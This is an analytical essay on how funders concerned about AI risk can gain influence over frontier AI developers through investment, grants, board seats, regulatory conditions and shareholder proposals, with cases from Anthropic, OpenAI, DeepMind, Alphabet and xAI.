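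Suppose a funder bought $10 million of shares at the $4 billion valuation. By May 2026 the company was worth about 241 times as much. If dilution halved the funder's percentage ownership, the stake would have been worth about $1.2 billion. Giving away 80 percent of that would provide nearly $1 billion, more than the $817 million that New Market Pitch counted for all safety companies.

Some of Anthropic's earliest investors were already known for their concern about AI risk, including Jaan Tallinn, who led the first large round. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and one of the largest donors to AI safety work, also invested early. In early 2025, he reportedly moved a stake worth about $500 million into a nonprofit vehicle. If that figure was based on the March 2025 share price, and later share issues diluted the stake by a quarter, the stake would have been worth about $5.9 billion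 by May 2026.

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX bought Anthropic shares in 2021, when its founder was also a prominent donor to AI safety, and collapsed in 2022. Its bankruptcy administrators sold the stake in 2024. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* puts the stake at roughly 8 percent and the sale price at a reported $884 million. Augment holds Anthropic shares, but FTX's bankruptcy was a public process. The proceeds went to FTX's creditors rather than to safety work, which shows that a plan to invest now and donate later can fail even when the investment succeeds.

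The founders gained the most. According to Financial Express, each sold about 3.4 million shares at the offering price of about $95, for roughly $320 million. Together they kept about 1.67 billion shares and options, worth around $160 billion at that price. They have pledged 80 percent of their Anthropic equity to charity, which would be about $128 billion. Anthropic has separately pledged at least 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund.

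If a tenth of the founders' $128 billion went to AI safety, the field would receive almost $13 billion. But the pledge is to charitable causes in general, and the money will arrive only when the founders give it. They may also have a reason to wait, because a founder who sells too many shares loses their place in Founder LLC. If gifts count as sales, the founders could lose control of the company by giving quickly.

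### Can the returns justify the investment?

The answer depends first on whether the company needed the money. If it didn't, the displacement argument applies, and the profit goes to safety work rather than to someone who would have spent it on other things. If the funding round might have failed, the investor is partly responsible for everything the company went on to do, good and bad.

A simple sum shows the difference:

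net effect = G + A × N

G is the good that the donated profits do, N is the company's overall effect on the world apart from those donations, and A is again the share of that effect that depends on this investor. Suppose G is 50 and N is −2,000 because the company sped up a dangerous race. For an investor who took a place that someone else wanted, A might be 0.001, which makes the net effect 50 − 2 = 48. For an early investor whose money helped the company survive, A might be 0.05, which makes the net effect 50 − 100 = −50. If the founding argument is correct and N is positive, both investments did good even without counting the donations.

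Early investors in Anthropic made the largest profits, but they probably also had a larger A than anyone who invested later, so they can't rely on their donations alone. They also need N to be positive or only slightly negative, which depends on the disputed question of whether Anthropic raised standards more than it sped up the race.

Other problems make G smaller than one would expect from the profit. The profits are greatest if AI advances very quickly, which also leaves less time to spend them well. A researcher who could have used $1 million in 2022 may be unable to use $50 million in 2027. The investor also has a conflict of interest while they hold the shares. Someone with $1 billion in Anthropic may hesitate to fund its critics or support a law that would slow it down. Moving the shares to a nonprofit, as Moskovitz did, removes the personal gain, but the nonprofit's budget then depends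 on Anthropic's success.

A new buyer faces different odds from an early investor. In the days before trading began, investors asked for six to seven times as many shares as were on offer, and the company's expected value was up to $1.4 trillion, according to the German article *Anthropic Aktie*. Someone who bought at a $1.4 trillion valuation would match the 120-fold gain in the earlier example only if Anthropic became worth $168 trillion, more than the world economy produces in a year.

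Anthropic wasn't short of money. The offering raised at least $81.3 billion, and the company already had $131 billion on hand. The funder's $10 million would have been at most about one eight-thousandth of the sum raised, and would have bought about 105,000 shares with roughly 0.0007 percent of the vote. Another buyer was waiting for the same shares. If the share price doubled, the funder would gain $10 million to give to safety work, but the same investment in any other company whose shares doubled would gain just as much.

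## Seeking influence through grants, board seats and private stakes

A funder who bought Anthropic shares at the listing got the same terms as every other buyer, but one who makes a grant or buys a stake before a developer goes public can negotiate for a board seat, access to information or a say in particular decisions. Several people who worried about AI risk have sought influence this way. To judge these attempts, we need to know what the funder paid, what rights they got, and what those rights achieved when the developer's managers wanted something else.

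### Open Philanthropy's seat at OpenAI

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, recommended giving $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit research group less than two years old. In return, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director.

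Open Philanthropy (2017) openly paid for influence at OpenAI, expecting most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than from what the money funded. OpenAI had first asked about funding for safety research, but Open Philanthropy proposed this larger partnership instead. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for alignment work, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy reasoned that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk.

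Open Philanthropy also wrote down that it would judge the result by whether the partnership had led to concrete differences in what OpenAI did, and whether OpenAI was still one of the few leading research groups. This was good practice, but the grant could qualify for renewal even if the board seat had changed nothing. OpenAI could pass the renewal test either by being a significant positive force or by becoming one with Open Philanthropy's help.

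The people involved were also close. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, then researchers at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy on technical matters and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Dario's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties, so readers could discount its judgment, but it still had no one independent to assess whether the grant was working.

The blogger Ben Hoffman thought that, in exchange for the board seat, OpenAI was getting an endorsement from a major funder of AI safety. He doubted that OpenAI wanted the grant for the money, because it was only about 3 percent of the roughly $1 billion OpenAI was expected to have. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, so everyone in the field could see how highly Open Philanthropy rated OpenAI.

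Defenders of the grant reply that OpenAI would have existed anyway. One of them, who had looked through messages from the time and talked to Karnofsky, thought OpenAI was effectively certain to start. Without the grant, it would probably have run short of money sooner and created its for-profit arm before 2019, or its other donors would have given more.

A critic answered that OpenAI might have survived without achieving the success that attracted Microsoft. He compared its research to drawing balls from an urn. If each draw costs $1 million and has a 1 percent chance of producing a model that impresses investors, spending $100 million gives a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent, chance of at least one success. Another $30 million raises it to 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73 percent. If OpenAI could spend $1 billion, success would be almost certain with or without the grant.

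The dispute therefore depends on how much of the expected $1 billion OpenAI could use. Elon Musk, its main early donor, gave $38 million, according to KTVU's *Live updates* on his later lawsuit against the company. The $30 million grant was large by comparison. Hoffman's 3 percent probably understates how much the money helped, which makes the grant's effect on AI capabilities harder to dismiss.

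Much less is known about what the board seat achieved. The same defender says that Karnofsky made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them, but adds that one director's influence is hard to establish and that the law may limit what anyone can share. OpenAI employed people to work on alignment, but Christiano, who led that research until 2021, was already there when Open Philanthropy announced the grant. OpenAI also created its for-profit arm and took Microsoft's first investment while the grant was running. The seat didn't prevent the change that exposed OpenAI to commercial pressure, although Karnofsky may not have wanted it to. He left the board in 2021, the year the Amodeis launched Anthropic.

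### The board that dismissed its chief executive

By November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board had about as much formal power as a safety-minded funder could want. It governed all of OpenAI's activities, most of its members were independent, and the independent directors owned no shares, according to OpenAI's (2023) November 17 announcement of Sam Altman's dismissal. The directors who voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman were chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and policy researcher Helen Toner.

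The board told the public only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. More detail came out in 2026, when Musk's lawsuit went to trial. Sutskever had written a report for other directors accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying," according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026). Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that Mira Murati, the technology chief who briefly replaced Altman, testified that he would say opposite things to different people.

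The board also couldn't rely on finding out what the chief executive was doing, even though it could dismiss him. McCauley testified that the structure worked only if managers kept the board informed, and that the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported from the courtroom that Toner learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter and wasn't surprised that nobody had told her.

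Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he had no warning of Sam Altman's dismissal. By the next day his lawyers were preparing a new company for OpenAI's staff, according to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership With OpenAI*. On November 20, Nadella announced that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would lead a new research team at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees were ready to quit, according to TechRepublic's *Sam Altman Officially Returns to OpenAI as CEO With New Board*.

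The directors appointed two new chief executives within days, but they couldn't make anyone work for them. Sutskever voted to bring Altman back because he feared the upheaval would destroy OpenAI.

The board weakened its position by not explaining the dismissal clearly. Nadella says he couldn't get clear reasons for it, and Courthouse News quotes him calling the affair "amateur city." Microsoft was a defendant in the trial, so he had reason to present its part in the crisis as a rescue. Still, if the directors had given staff and partners documented reasons on the first day, they might have kept more of their support. They might have failed anyway, because many employees had valuable shares and Microsoft was offering jobs to the whole staff.

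Microsoft suggested 14 names for the new board, but only Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, later became a director, according to Lopatto (2026). Toner and McCauley, the directors who cared most about safety, left, and Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that their replacements lacked similar safety experience. In 2024 OpenAI disbanded her team and the Superalignment team, which had studied how to keep very powerful AI under human control. It might have done so under the old board too, but the failed dismissal had removed two directors likely to object.

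Musk's attempt at influence also failed. He wanted control of OpenAI and most of its economic value, and left the board in 2018 when the other founders wouldn't agree. Years later he could only sue, arguing that OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The judge dismissed his claims in May 2026.

### What two attorneys general obtained

In 2024 OpenAI planned to end its nonprofit's oversight of its for-profit business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it holds charitable assets, had authority to review the plan. Without buying shares or giving grants, they secured much more specific powers over safety than Open Philanthropy did with its $30 million grant.

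In the October 2025 restructuring, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation received a stake of about 26 percent, then worth $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). It controls the company through Class N shares, which give it the sole right to appoint the company's directors.

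The most unusual condition is that, on safety and security, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). On paper, this rule is stricter than Anthropic's.

The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee that can order changes to a model or halt its release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires a contract between the Foundation and the company to give the committee an effective right of approval over the company's safety decisions. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, can't be a director of the company, but he may attend all its board meetings and must receive whatever information its directors get.

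These powers have weak points:

- Bret Taylor chairs both the Foundation's board and the company's. The conditions require only two Foundation directors who don't also sit on the company's board, so the people who are supposed to check the company may largely be the people who run it.
- The Foundation's board can decide to give up its Class N shares.
- California gets at least 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights. It also gets advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority. Notice gives the attorney general time to object but is not a veto.

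Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counts 20 concessions and calls the result a substantial improvement on the original plan, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. Both judgments are reasonable, because the conditions are much better than those OpenAI first proposed and the company's investors have a larger claim on its future profits than before.

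In September 2026, Paul Christiano, who founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, returned to OpenAI as a director of the Foundation and a member of the committee. He attends the company's board as an observer, according to the OpenAI Foundation. The committee gains someone who can judge technical evidence for himself. But the US government loses some of his help. He also advises its center that evaluates frontier models, and he will stay out of the center's work on OpenAI and all of its model evaluations.

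Outsiders still can't tell whether the committee would stop a release that managers wanted. Late in September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within what users had authorized. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* attributes the explanation to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, and doesn't mention the committee. Managers may have held the model back because they knew the committee would refuse it, or the committee may have had no part in the decision. OpenAI could settle such questions by including in its mandatory annual report on its mission how many releases the committee examined, changed or delayed.

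### Jaan Tallinn's stakes in DeepMind and Anthropic

Jaan Tallinn invested more than $100 million of his Skype fortune in more than 100 startups, including AI developers. He told Semafor that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care" (*The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*). He also hoped that a careful shareholder could steer a company toward safety.

Tallinn served on DeepMind's board, and his investment fund ended up with about 1 percent of the company. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and press reports at the time described safety terms in the deal, including an ethics board to oversee how Google used the technology. A shareholder with 1 percent could hardly have imposed these terms, so DeepMind's founders probably did most of the bargaining. Google never disclosed who sat on the ethics board, and DeepMind later tried and failed to get a more independent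 legal structure. The former shareholders had already sold their shares, so they had little power to hold Google to its promises.

Tallinn had doubts about Anthropic from the beginning. He liked the idea of a developer focused on safety, but saw that another developer would add to the race. He led Anthropic's $124 million first round anyway. He could have had a board seat, the strongest right he was likely to get, but he refused it and recommended Luke Muehlhauser, an Open Philanthropy researcher who shared his concerns. Refusing the seat kept him free to campaign. In April 2026 he told the podcast host Steve Hsu that a seat would have been a conflict of interest and would have interfered with his work at the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded.

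In 2023 the institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Anthropic and the other developers Tallinn had funded didn't sign. "Plan A failed," he told Semafor, complaining that people who were worried in private avoided acting in public. He still thought Anthropic was the most careful developer and said it had delayed its Claude chatbot over safety concerns. But he said his investments had not given him a way to make a developer slow down.

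His influence seems to have shrunk since then. When Hsu asked whether he had helped persuade Anthropic to limit access to Mythos, Tallinn said not directly. He said Anthropic had grown so much that each stakeholder had "less and less voice," and that events moved too fast to follow from abroad. He added that he doesn't think he can make a company do something it doesn't want to do.

Tallinn's later defense of his investments relies much less on influence. He argues that well-known founders have no trouble raising money, and that without his investment Anthropic would have taken venture capital from the start. He gives more to safety work when he is richer, and his shares gain most if AI advances quickly, which is also when his gifts are most needed. His grants through one fund rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024, and he says that fund accounts for about half of his giving.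 He concedes that private shares are hard to sell, so relying on them to fund safety work works badly if the danger arrives soon.

Critics object that an investment is also an endorsement. One person turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, partly to avoid signaling approval and partly because he expected the shares to bias him. Another critic suggested that Tallinn publish his concerns about a company before he invests. Prospective employees could then judge those concerns, and others could hold the managers to account.

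Tallinn acknowledges that the endorsement problem made him hesitate. He also thinks it plausible, though he isn't sure, that investors known for their concern about AI helped Anthropic recruit its first staff. This weakens his case more than he admits. Few of the investors who could have supplied the same money would have been as reassuring to a researcher wondering whether Anthropic took safety seriously. Hoffman had made much the same point about OpenAI. Funders known for their concern about AI should treat their reputation as part of what they contribute, and ask for rights in return.

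### How corporate investors get influence without votes

The largest investors in AI developers often have few formal votes. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, 2021 and 2023, including $10 billion in the last round, but had no seat on the board that dismissed Altman. It accepted an observer seat after his return, then gave it up in July 2024 while competition regulators were examining the relationship. Anthropic's strategic partners mostly hold non-voting shares, and FTX's stake in the company, which reportedly cost $500 million, also had no votes.

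Microsoft's power came from its contracts. Piedmont Exedra lists several rights that Nadella described in court:

- a license to develop commercial products from OpenAI's technology
- a part in OpenAI's "major decisions" where they affected the sale of that technology
- the right to place 20 full-time Microsoft employees inside OpenAI, rising in the future to one for every ten OpenAI employees

At a company of 3,000 people, the last of these would allow 300 embedded staff, who would learn more than a board observer could from a few meetings a year.

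Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power, giving up capacity that its own AI teams wanted, so the two companies depended on each other. Nadella called the investment a "one-way door," according to GeekWire. He testified that a mass departure of OpenAI's staff would also have hurt Microsoft, The American Bazaar reports. During the 2023 crisis, he worked to keep OpenAI running under the chief executive he knew. Microsoft had never sought these rights to make OpenAI more cautious, and it had no commercial reason to use them that way.

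A philanthropist can't offer a developer a supercomputer, but can model an agreement on Microsoft's contracts. The agreement could let evaluators work inside the company and require managers to consult them before certain decisions.

### Which rights to ask for, and when

The table ranks rights by how much they let a funder do when managers disagree. The ranking is a judgment based on these few cases, and a contract's exact wording can move a right up or down.

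| Right | What the holder can do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Veto over named decisions, such as a model release or a change of mission | Stop the decision without anyone else's support | The contract defines the decision too narrowly, or the holder is afraid to refuse |
| Power to appoint most of the board | Replace the directors, and through them the chief executive | Staff and business partners side with the chief executive |
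| One voting seat on the board | See board papers, argue and vote | The other directors outvote the holder |
| Embedded staff or guaranteed information | Discover problems early | Nobody has to act on what they find |
| Observer seat | Listen and advise | The directors ignore the advice |
| Advance notice of major changes | Object in public or go to court | The notice period is too short |
| Regular talks with managers | Ask questions | Managers listen politely and change nothing |

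A veto comes first because its holders have so little to do when they use it. When OpenAI's directors removed their chief executive in 2023, they had to find a replacement, keep the staff and reassure Microsoft within days. A committee that halts one release leaves everyone in their jobs, so the staff may be angry but have less reason to leave. Control of the board, unlike a veto, can make a developer do something new, such as hire more safety researchers.

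Any right to decide should come with a right to information. The contract should list the documents the holder will get, such as test results and incident reports, and set a deadline for delivering them after an event. It should also specify who can enforce it in court. California's agreement with OpenAI names the court that will hear disputes, and the agreement can't end without both sides' written consent.

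Rights should also survive changes in people and ownership. A right to nominate a director is more durable than a seat given to a named person, because the funder can choose a successor if the director resigns. Some investors lose their rights when their share of the company falls below a minimum, so a funder who expects dilution should negotiate a low minimum or none.

Influence over a developer is much easier to get early. Open Philanthropy got a vote on OpenAI's board for $30 million in 2017, while Microsoft had invested more than 430 times as much by 2023 without getting one. A young developer has fewer other offers, and its founders haven't yet promised control to anyone else. They may also value a respected funder's name more than they will later.

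A funder who wasn't involved at the start can still gain influence when the developer needs its consent. The attorneys general had little day-to-day influence over OpenAI, but OpenAI would have struggled to restructure over their objections. Private investors can have similar leverage if a merger or a new class of shares requires their approval. Paying in installments gives a funder more of these opportunities, provided the agreement lets it stop paying. Open Philanthropy paid annually and planned yearly reviews, but described them as informal.

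The last good opportunity to gain influence usually comes before a public listing, because private investors' special rights commonly end when the shares start trading. A right meant to last beyond that date has to be in the company's charter or in a separate contract that the listing doesn't cancel.

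## Seeking influence as a shareholder of a listed developer

A funder without special rights can still use ordinary shareholder rights. The $10 million could go into Alphabet (which owns Google DeepMind), Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, SpaceX (which owns xAI) or Anthropic. At Microsoft and Amazon, every share has one vote and nobody holds a majority. At the other four, founders can outvote everyone else, though Anthropic's founders must agree among themselves to use their 50.1 percent.

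### Five steps, from a letter to a sale

| Step | What it costs the investor | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Private letter | A few days' work | Nothing |
| Joint letter | Weeks of negotiation over the wording | Nothing |
| Shareholder proposal | Holding shares for at least a year, drafting, and perhaps a lawsuit | Put it to a vote or give reasons for leaving it out |
| Vote against directors | Almost nothing | Count the votes; at some companies, a director who loses must offer to resign |
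| Sale | Future gains and the right to vote | Nothing |

A private letter suits a request that managers can grant without embarrassment, such as publishing a test result. A large pension fund can usually get a meeting, but someone with $10 million in Alphabet may get only a polite reply from investor relations.

A joint letter carries more weight because its signatories own more shares between them. In the United States, investors who agree to act together and hold more than 5 percent of a class of shares may have to disclose this publicly, so they should take legal advice first. Even a powerful group can fail. In June 2026 the Council of Institutional Investors (CII), an association of pension funds and other large investors, asked SpaceX for a meeting and urged it to reconsider how little say it planned to give shareholders (CII, 2026). SpaceX went public three days later with bylaws that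 still opted out of shareholder proposals, according to *More Cos. Will Copy SpaceX's Shareholder Proposal Opt-Out* (Manesh, 2026).

A shareholder proposal is a request of up to 500 words that the company prints in its proxy statement, the document it sends to shareholders before the annual meeting. Under a federal regulation, Rule 14a-8, the sponsor must have held at least $25,000 of voting shares for one year, $15,000 for two years or $2,000 for three. Someone who first bought Anthropic shares at the November 2026 listing can't file a proposal until November 2027, probably for the 2028 meeting. Nearly all proposals are non-binding, so directors may ignore one even if shareholders approve it.

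Voting against a director takes less effort and targets an individual. At Alphabet, a director who fails to get a majority must offer to resign, and the board's governance committee considers the offer. An investor who is unhappy with Alphabet's oversight of AI might start by voting against Roger Ferguson, who chairs its Risk and Compliance Committee. He was re-elected in June 2026 with 98.5 percent of the vote, so few shareholders, if any, used that vote to complain about AI risk.

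An investor who sells its shares can no longer vote or file proposals, and one investor's sale barely affects a large company's cost of capital. Selling is therefore more useful as a threat. Before selling, the investor can write to the company, set a deadline, and say that it will sell and publicly explain why if the company does nothing.

### How founders' votes change the result

Suppose insiders hold 60 percent of the votes and all oppose a proposal, which gets 16 percent overall. The other shareholders cast only 40 percent of the votes, so their support was much higher than it looks:

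support among other shareholders = overall support / (1 − insiders' share of votes cast)

0.16 / (1 − 0.60) = 0.40

The proposal won 40 percent of other shareholders' votes. It would have failed even with all of their votes, because these made up only 40 percent of the total.

The formula uses votes cast because not all shareholders vote. Alphabet's Class B shares, which insiders hold almost entirely, carry ten votes each and make up 58.9 percent of all possible votes. At the 2026 meeting, they could supply 8.36 billion of the 12.37 billion votes cast on shareholder proposals, or 67.6 percent. A proposal about AI training data received 12.2 percent of the votes cast. If all Class B votes went against it, its support among the other 32.4 percent was almost 38 percent.

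*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) uses this method and assumes that every Class B share voted with the board. Alphabet doesn't publish votes by class, so the result is an upper estimate. If any Class B holders supported the request or didn't vote, support among other shareholders was lower.

The same analysis estimates that about 96 percent of other shareholders' votes supported a proposal to give all shares equal votes. The proposal still failed, with 31.1 percent of the total vote. At Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg holds 60.8 percent of the votes, a similar proposal got 26.5 percent.

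Elon Musk is even harder to outvote at SpaceX. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) estimated that he would hold about 82.4 percent of the votes after the listing, so a proposal he opposed could get no more than 17.6 percent. He has much less protection at Tesla, which has only one class of shares. A shareholder proposal there won 49 percent in November 2025, according to The Standard's *SpaceX IPO gives Musk sweeping power and curbs shareholder rights*.

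An investor who wants to win a vote should therefore look at Amazon or Microsoft first. Both supply computing power to other frontier developers, so the investor could use a proposal to ask what safety conditions they attach to it.

### What the AI proposals asked for

Investors have filed more AI proposals each year and given them less support. Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote, reports in *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) that average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4 percent in 2024 to 9.8 percent in 2025 and 7.6 percent in 2026. The averages partly reflect which requests reached the ballot, so they don't show that the same investors changed their minds.

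The table lists Alphabet's 2026 proposals about AI or closely related matters. A dash means that there is no comparable 2025 result.

| Request to Alphabet | Sponsor | Subject | 2025 vote | 2026 vote | 2026 estimate without Class B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report on oversight of AI training data | National Legal and Policy Center | Data use and privacy | 12.3% | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Report on risks from AI-generated misinformation | Vancity Investment Management | Misinformation | – | 9.3% | 28.6% |
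| Explain how climate goals fit with data centers' demand for power | Trillium and others | Environment | 8.2% | 7.3% | 22.6% |
| Report on weaknesses in the handling of user and customer data | Zevin Asset Management, for two clients | Privacy | – | 6.0% | 18.5% |
| Write AI oversight into the audit committee's charter | SHARE, for the United Church of Canada's pension plan | Board oversight | – | 3.7% | 11.5% |
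| Report on water use in AI development | Inspire Investing | Environment | – | 1.5% | 4.6% |

At Meta, the National Legal and Policy Center's request about training data got 9.9 percent of the vote in 2025 and 10.2 percent in 2026. The AI proposal with the most support at the three companies in 2026 was a request at Amazon about data centers and climate goals, which got 18.4 percent, down from 20.1 percent in 2025. A similar request at Meta got 6.9 percent. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that all three companies opposed the climate requests, saying they already publish enough. A proposal at Amazon for an AI advisory council focused on workers got 0.001 percent.

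None of these proposals addressed severe risks, such as a model that helps criminals attack computer systems or escapes its developer's control. SHARE's request about Alphabet's audit committee came closest, because that committee could have questioned managers about dangerous models, but the request dealt only with who should oversee AI. Alphabet replied that its board already had technical expertise and a risk committee.

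Glass Lewis takes the low vote for SHARE's proposal as a sign that investors won't override a board unless a sponsor identifies a clear problem and a sensible solution. It also suggests investors may have worried about giving audit committees too much work. A proposal about severe risk might do better if it pointed to a specific failure, such as a pledge the company had dropped, and asked for a report on it. Asking the company to delay a model would be riskier, because companies can leave proposals about their ordinary business off the ballot.

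Sponsors sometimes withdraw a proposal after the company agrees to act, which can achieve more than a vote. In 2025, sponsors withdrew three proposals that Amazon had tried to exclude. Glass Lewis doesn't report what the sponsors had requested or whether Amazon offered anything in return, and it identifies no AI proposal that ended in an agreement.

The next round of requests will be about money. SOC Investment Group, which advises pension funds linked to trade unions, has filed proposals for the 2027 meetings of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. According to its page *Artificial Intelligence*, SOC is asking each company to disclose how much revenue its AI products bring in and how much it needs to earn a competitive return on its spending. If the figures were disappointing, shareholders might press for fewer data centers, which could slow the development of dangerous models, but good figures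 would encourage the companies to build more. SOC isn't asking how the companies manage severe risks, although it acknowledges on the same page that AI may pose existential ones.

Activist investors, who buy shares to demand changes, are also focusing more on money. *When AI Becomes The Activist's Thesis* (The Legal 500, 2026) gives the example of a fund that argued the market had wrongly dismissed the software company Figma as an AI "laggard." Investors like these might use stronger voting rights to push a developer to move faster, so the overwhelming support for equal votes at Alphabet does not show that shareholders want caution.

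### What a failed vote can achieve

Most shareholder proposals fail. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026) reports that about 7 percent of proposals across the market won a majority. A losing sponsor can still get the company's written reasons for opposing the request, which can be useful later if events prove them wrong. Strong support from outside shareholders also helps the sponsor find partners for a joint letter.

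Under Rule 14a-8, a company can exclude a repeat shareholder proposal if support in the latest vote was below 5 percent after one vote within five years, 15 percent after two, or 25 percent after three or more. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* expects the proposals on training data and climate goals to qualify again in 2027. That looks too optimistic, because both have now had two votes and neither reached 15 percent. The founders' votes count towards these thresholds, so the company can exclude a proposal even if more than a third of outside shareholders supported it.

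A company may also act before the vote to make a proposal look unnecessary. Alphabet created its Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025 and cited it as a reason to oppose SHARE's request. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* calls SHARE's proposal the only one that arguably influenced the company. But the committee existed eight months before the vote, and Alphabet may have created it for other reasons. Without letters or internal documents showing what prompted the decision, SHARE can't claim much credit.

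The threat of a vote can also lead managers to negotiate. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, considers this a misuse of the rule. It infers from the high number of withdrawn proposals that many sponsors really want a compromise, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescission Of Rule 14a-8* (2026). For an investor who cares about safety, though, a compromise would usually be the best available result.

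### Who decides whether a proposal reaches the ballot

A company that wanted to leave out a shareholder proposal used to ask the SEC's staff for a no-action letter, a statement that they would not object. The staff assessed the company's reasons and often refused. In November 2025 they stopped assessing most requests. Jones Day's *SEC Upends No-Action Letter Review Process For 2026 Proxy Season* (2025) explains that companies could still get a letter by stating that they had a reasonable basis for the exclusion. In August 2026 the SEC announced that its staff would stop sending even those letters, according to National Law Review's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Shareholder Proposal Rule and Modernize Proxy Solicitation* (2026).

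The change seems to have mattered at Amazon. In 2025 the company tried to exclude twelve proposals. The SEC's staff agreed that it could exclude five, sponsors withdrew three, and four went to a vote. In 2026 Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none went to a vote.

A sponsor can still sue a company that excludes its proposal. A&O Shearman's *Filling The Void* (2026) counts six such lawsuits in the 2026 season. Three were settled, courts largely sided with the company in two, and the sponsor won one. AT&T agreed to include a proposal on workforce diversity soon after several New York pension funds sued. For a small foundation, a lawsuit could cost much more than the shares it needs to file a proposal.

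On September 16, 2026, the SEC proposed abolishing Rule 14a-8, its nearly 85-year-old rule on shareholder proposals. *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (SEC, 2026) would leave the role of these proposals to state law and companies' own governing documents. The SEC mainly argues that it never had the authority to make the rule. It adds that proposals cost companies a lot and rarely win.

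The rule still applies for now, and A&O Shearman thinks the change is unlikely to affect the 2027 meetings. Experts quoted in *SEC shareholder proposal changes* (Webb and Gambetta, 2026) say opponents may also go to court, which could put the change on hold.

Without the rule, investors could still present proposals at many annual meetings but would have to send voting materials to other shareholders themselves. The SEC also wants to help companies respond to such campaigns. Most shareholders vote in advance by returning a card that authorizes managers to vote on their behalf. Under the new rules, managers could vote those shares as they saw fit on an outside investor's proposal, unless the shareholder ticked a box to stop them.

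State law would then matter much more. Alphabet, Amazon and many other large companies are incorporated in Delaware, which has not settled whether shareholders have a right to vote on non-binding proposals. The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, suggested in October 2025 that they may not. Cooley's *'We Will Get By, We Will Survive'* (2025) explains that the Delaware Supreme Court might have to decide. If it agreed with Atkins, Delaware companies could exclude almost every proposal of the kind investors now file. Sullivan & Cromwell estimate that such a rule would have removed most or all of the proposals from these companies' recent ballots.

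Shareholders of a Delaware company could still propose binding changes to its bylaws. But directors, not shareholders, manage the company, so a court would probably reject a bylaw that ordered the board to delay a model. A court would be more likely to uphold a bylaw that set a procedure, such as a committee review before each release.

Texas already has a stricter law on shareholder proposals, which applies only to listed companies that choose it (Speck, Meskill and Leitch, 2025, *New Texas Law Applicable to "Nationally Listed Corporations" Sets Forth Heightened Requirements*). A sponsor must own $1 million of shares or 3 percent of the company, hold them for six months, and ask the holders of at least 67 percent of the votes for support. The funder with $10 million could easily afford the shares. At SpaceX, however, shareholders other than Musk together hold less than 18 percent of the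 votes, so a sponsor would have to ask Musk too to reach 67 percent.

Law360's *Investors Wary Of State Shareholder Proposal Retrenchment* reports that investor advocates fear states will compete for companies by weakening shareholders' rights. Texas has given them some reason to worry. An investor who relies on filing shareholder proposals should check where a company is incorporated, what its bylaws require, and how easily its directors can change them.

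### Investors and the Grok image scandal

In January 2026, people used xAI's chatbot Grok to create huge numbers of sexualized images of real people without their consent, including images of children. According to Gizmodo, one researcher found that Grok was producing about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, while the next five websites producing such images averaged 79 an hour.

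On January 6, during the scandal, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion. The investors included Nvidia, the fund manager Fidelity and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, according to TechCentral.ie's *XAI raises $20bn despite Grok controversy* (2026). They had much more leverage than an ordinary shareholder, since they could have made better safeguards a condition of the money. The Atlantic asked several of xAI's top investors about the images, and none commented, according to The Verge Today's *All's quiet on the xAI investor front* (2026). They may have complained in private, but there is no public sign that they asked for anything.

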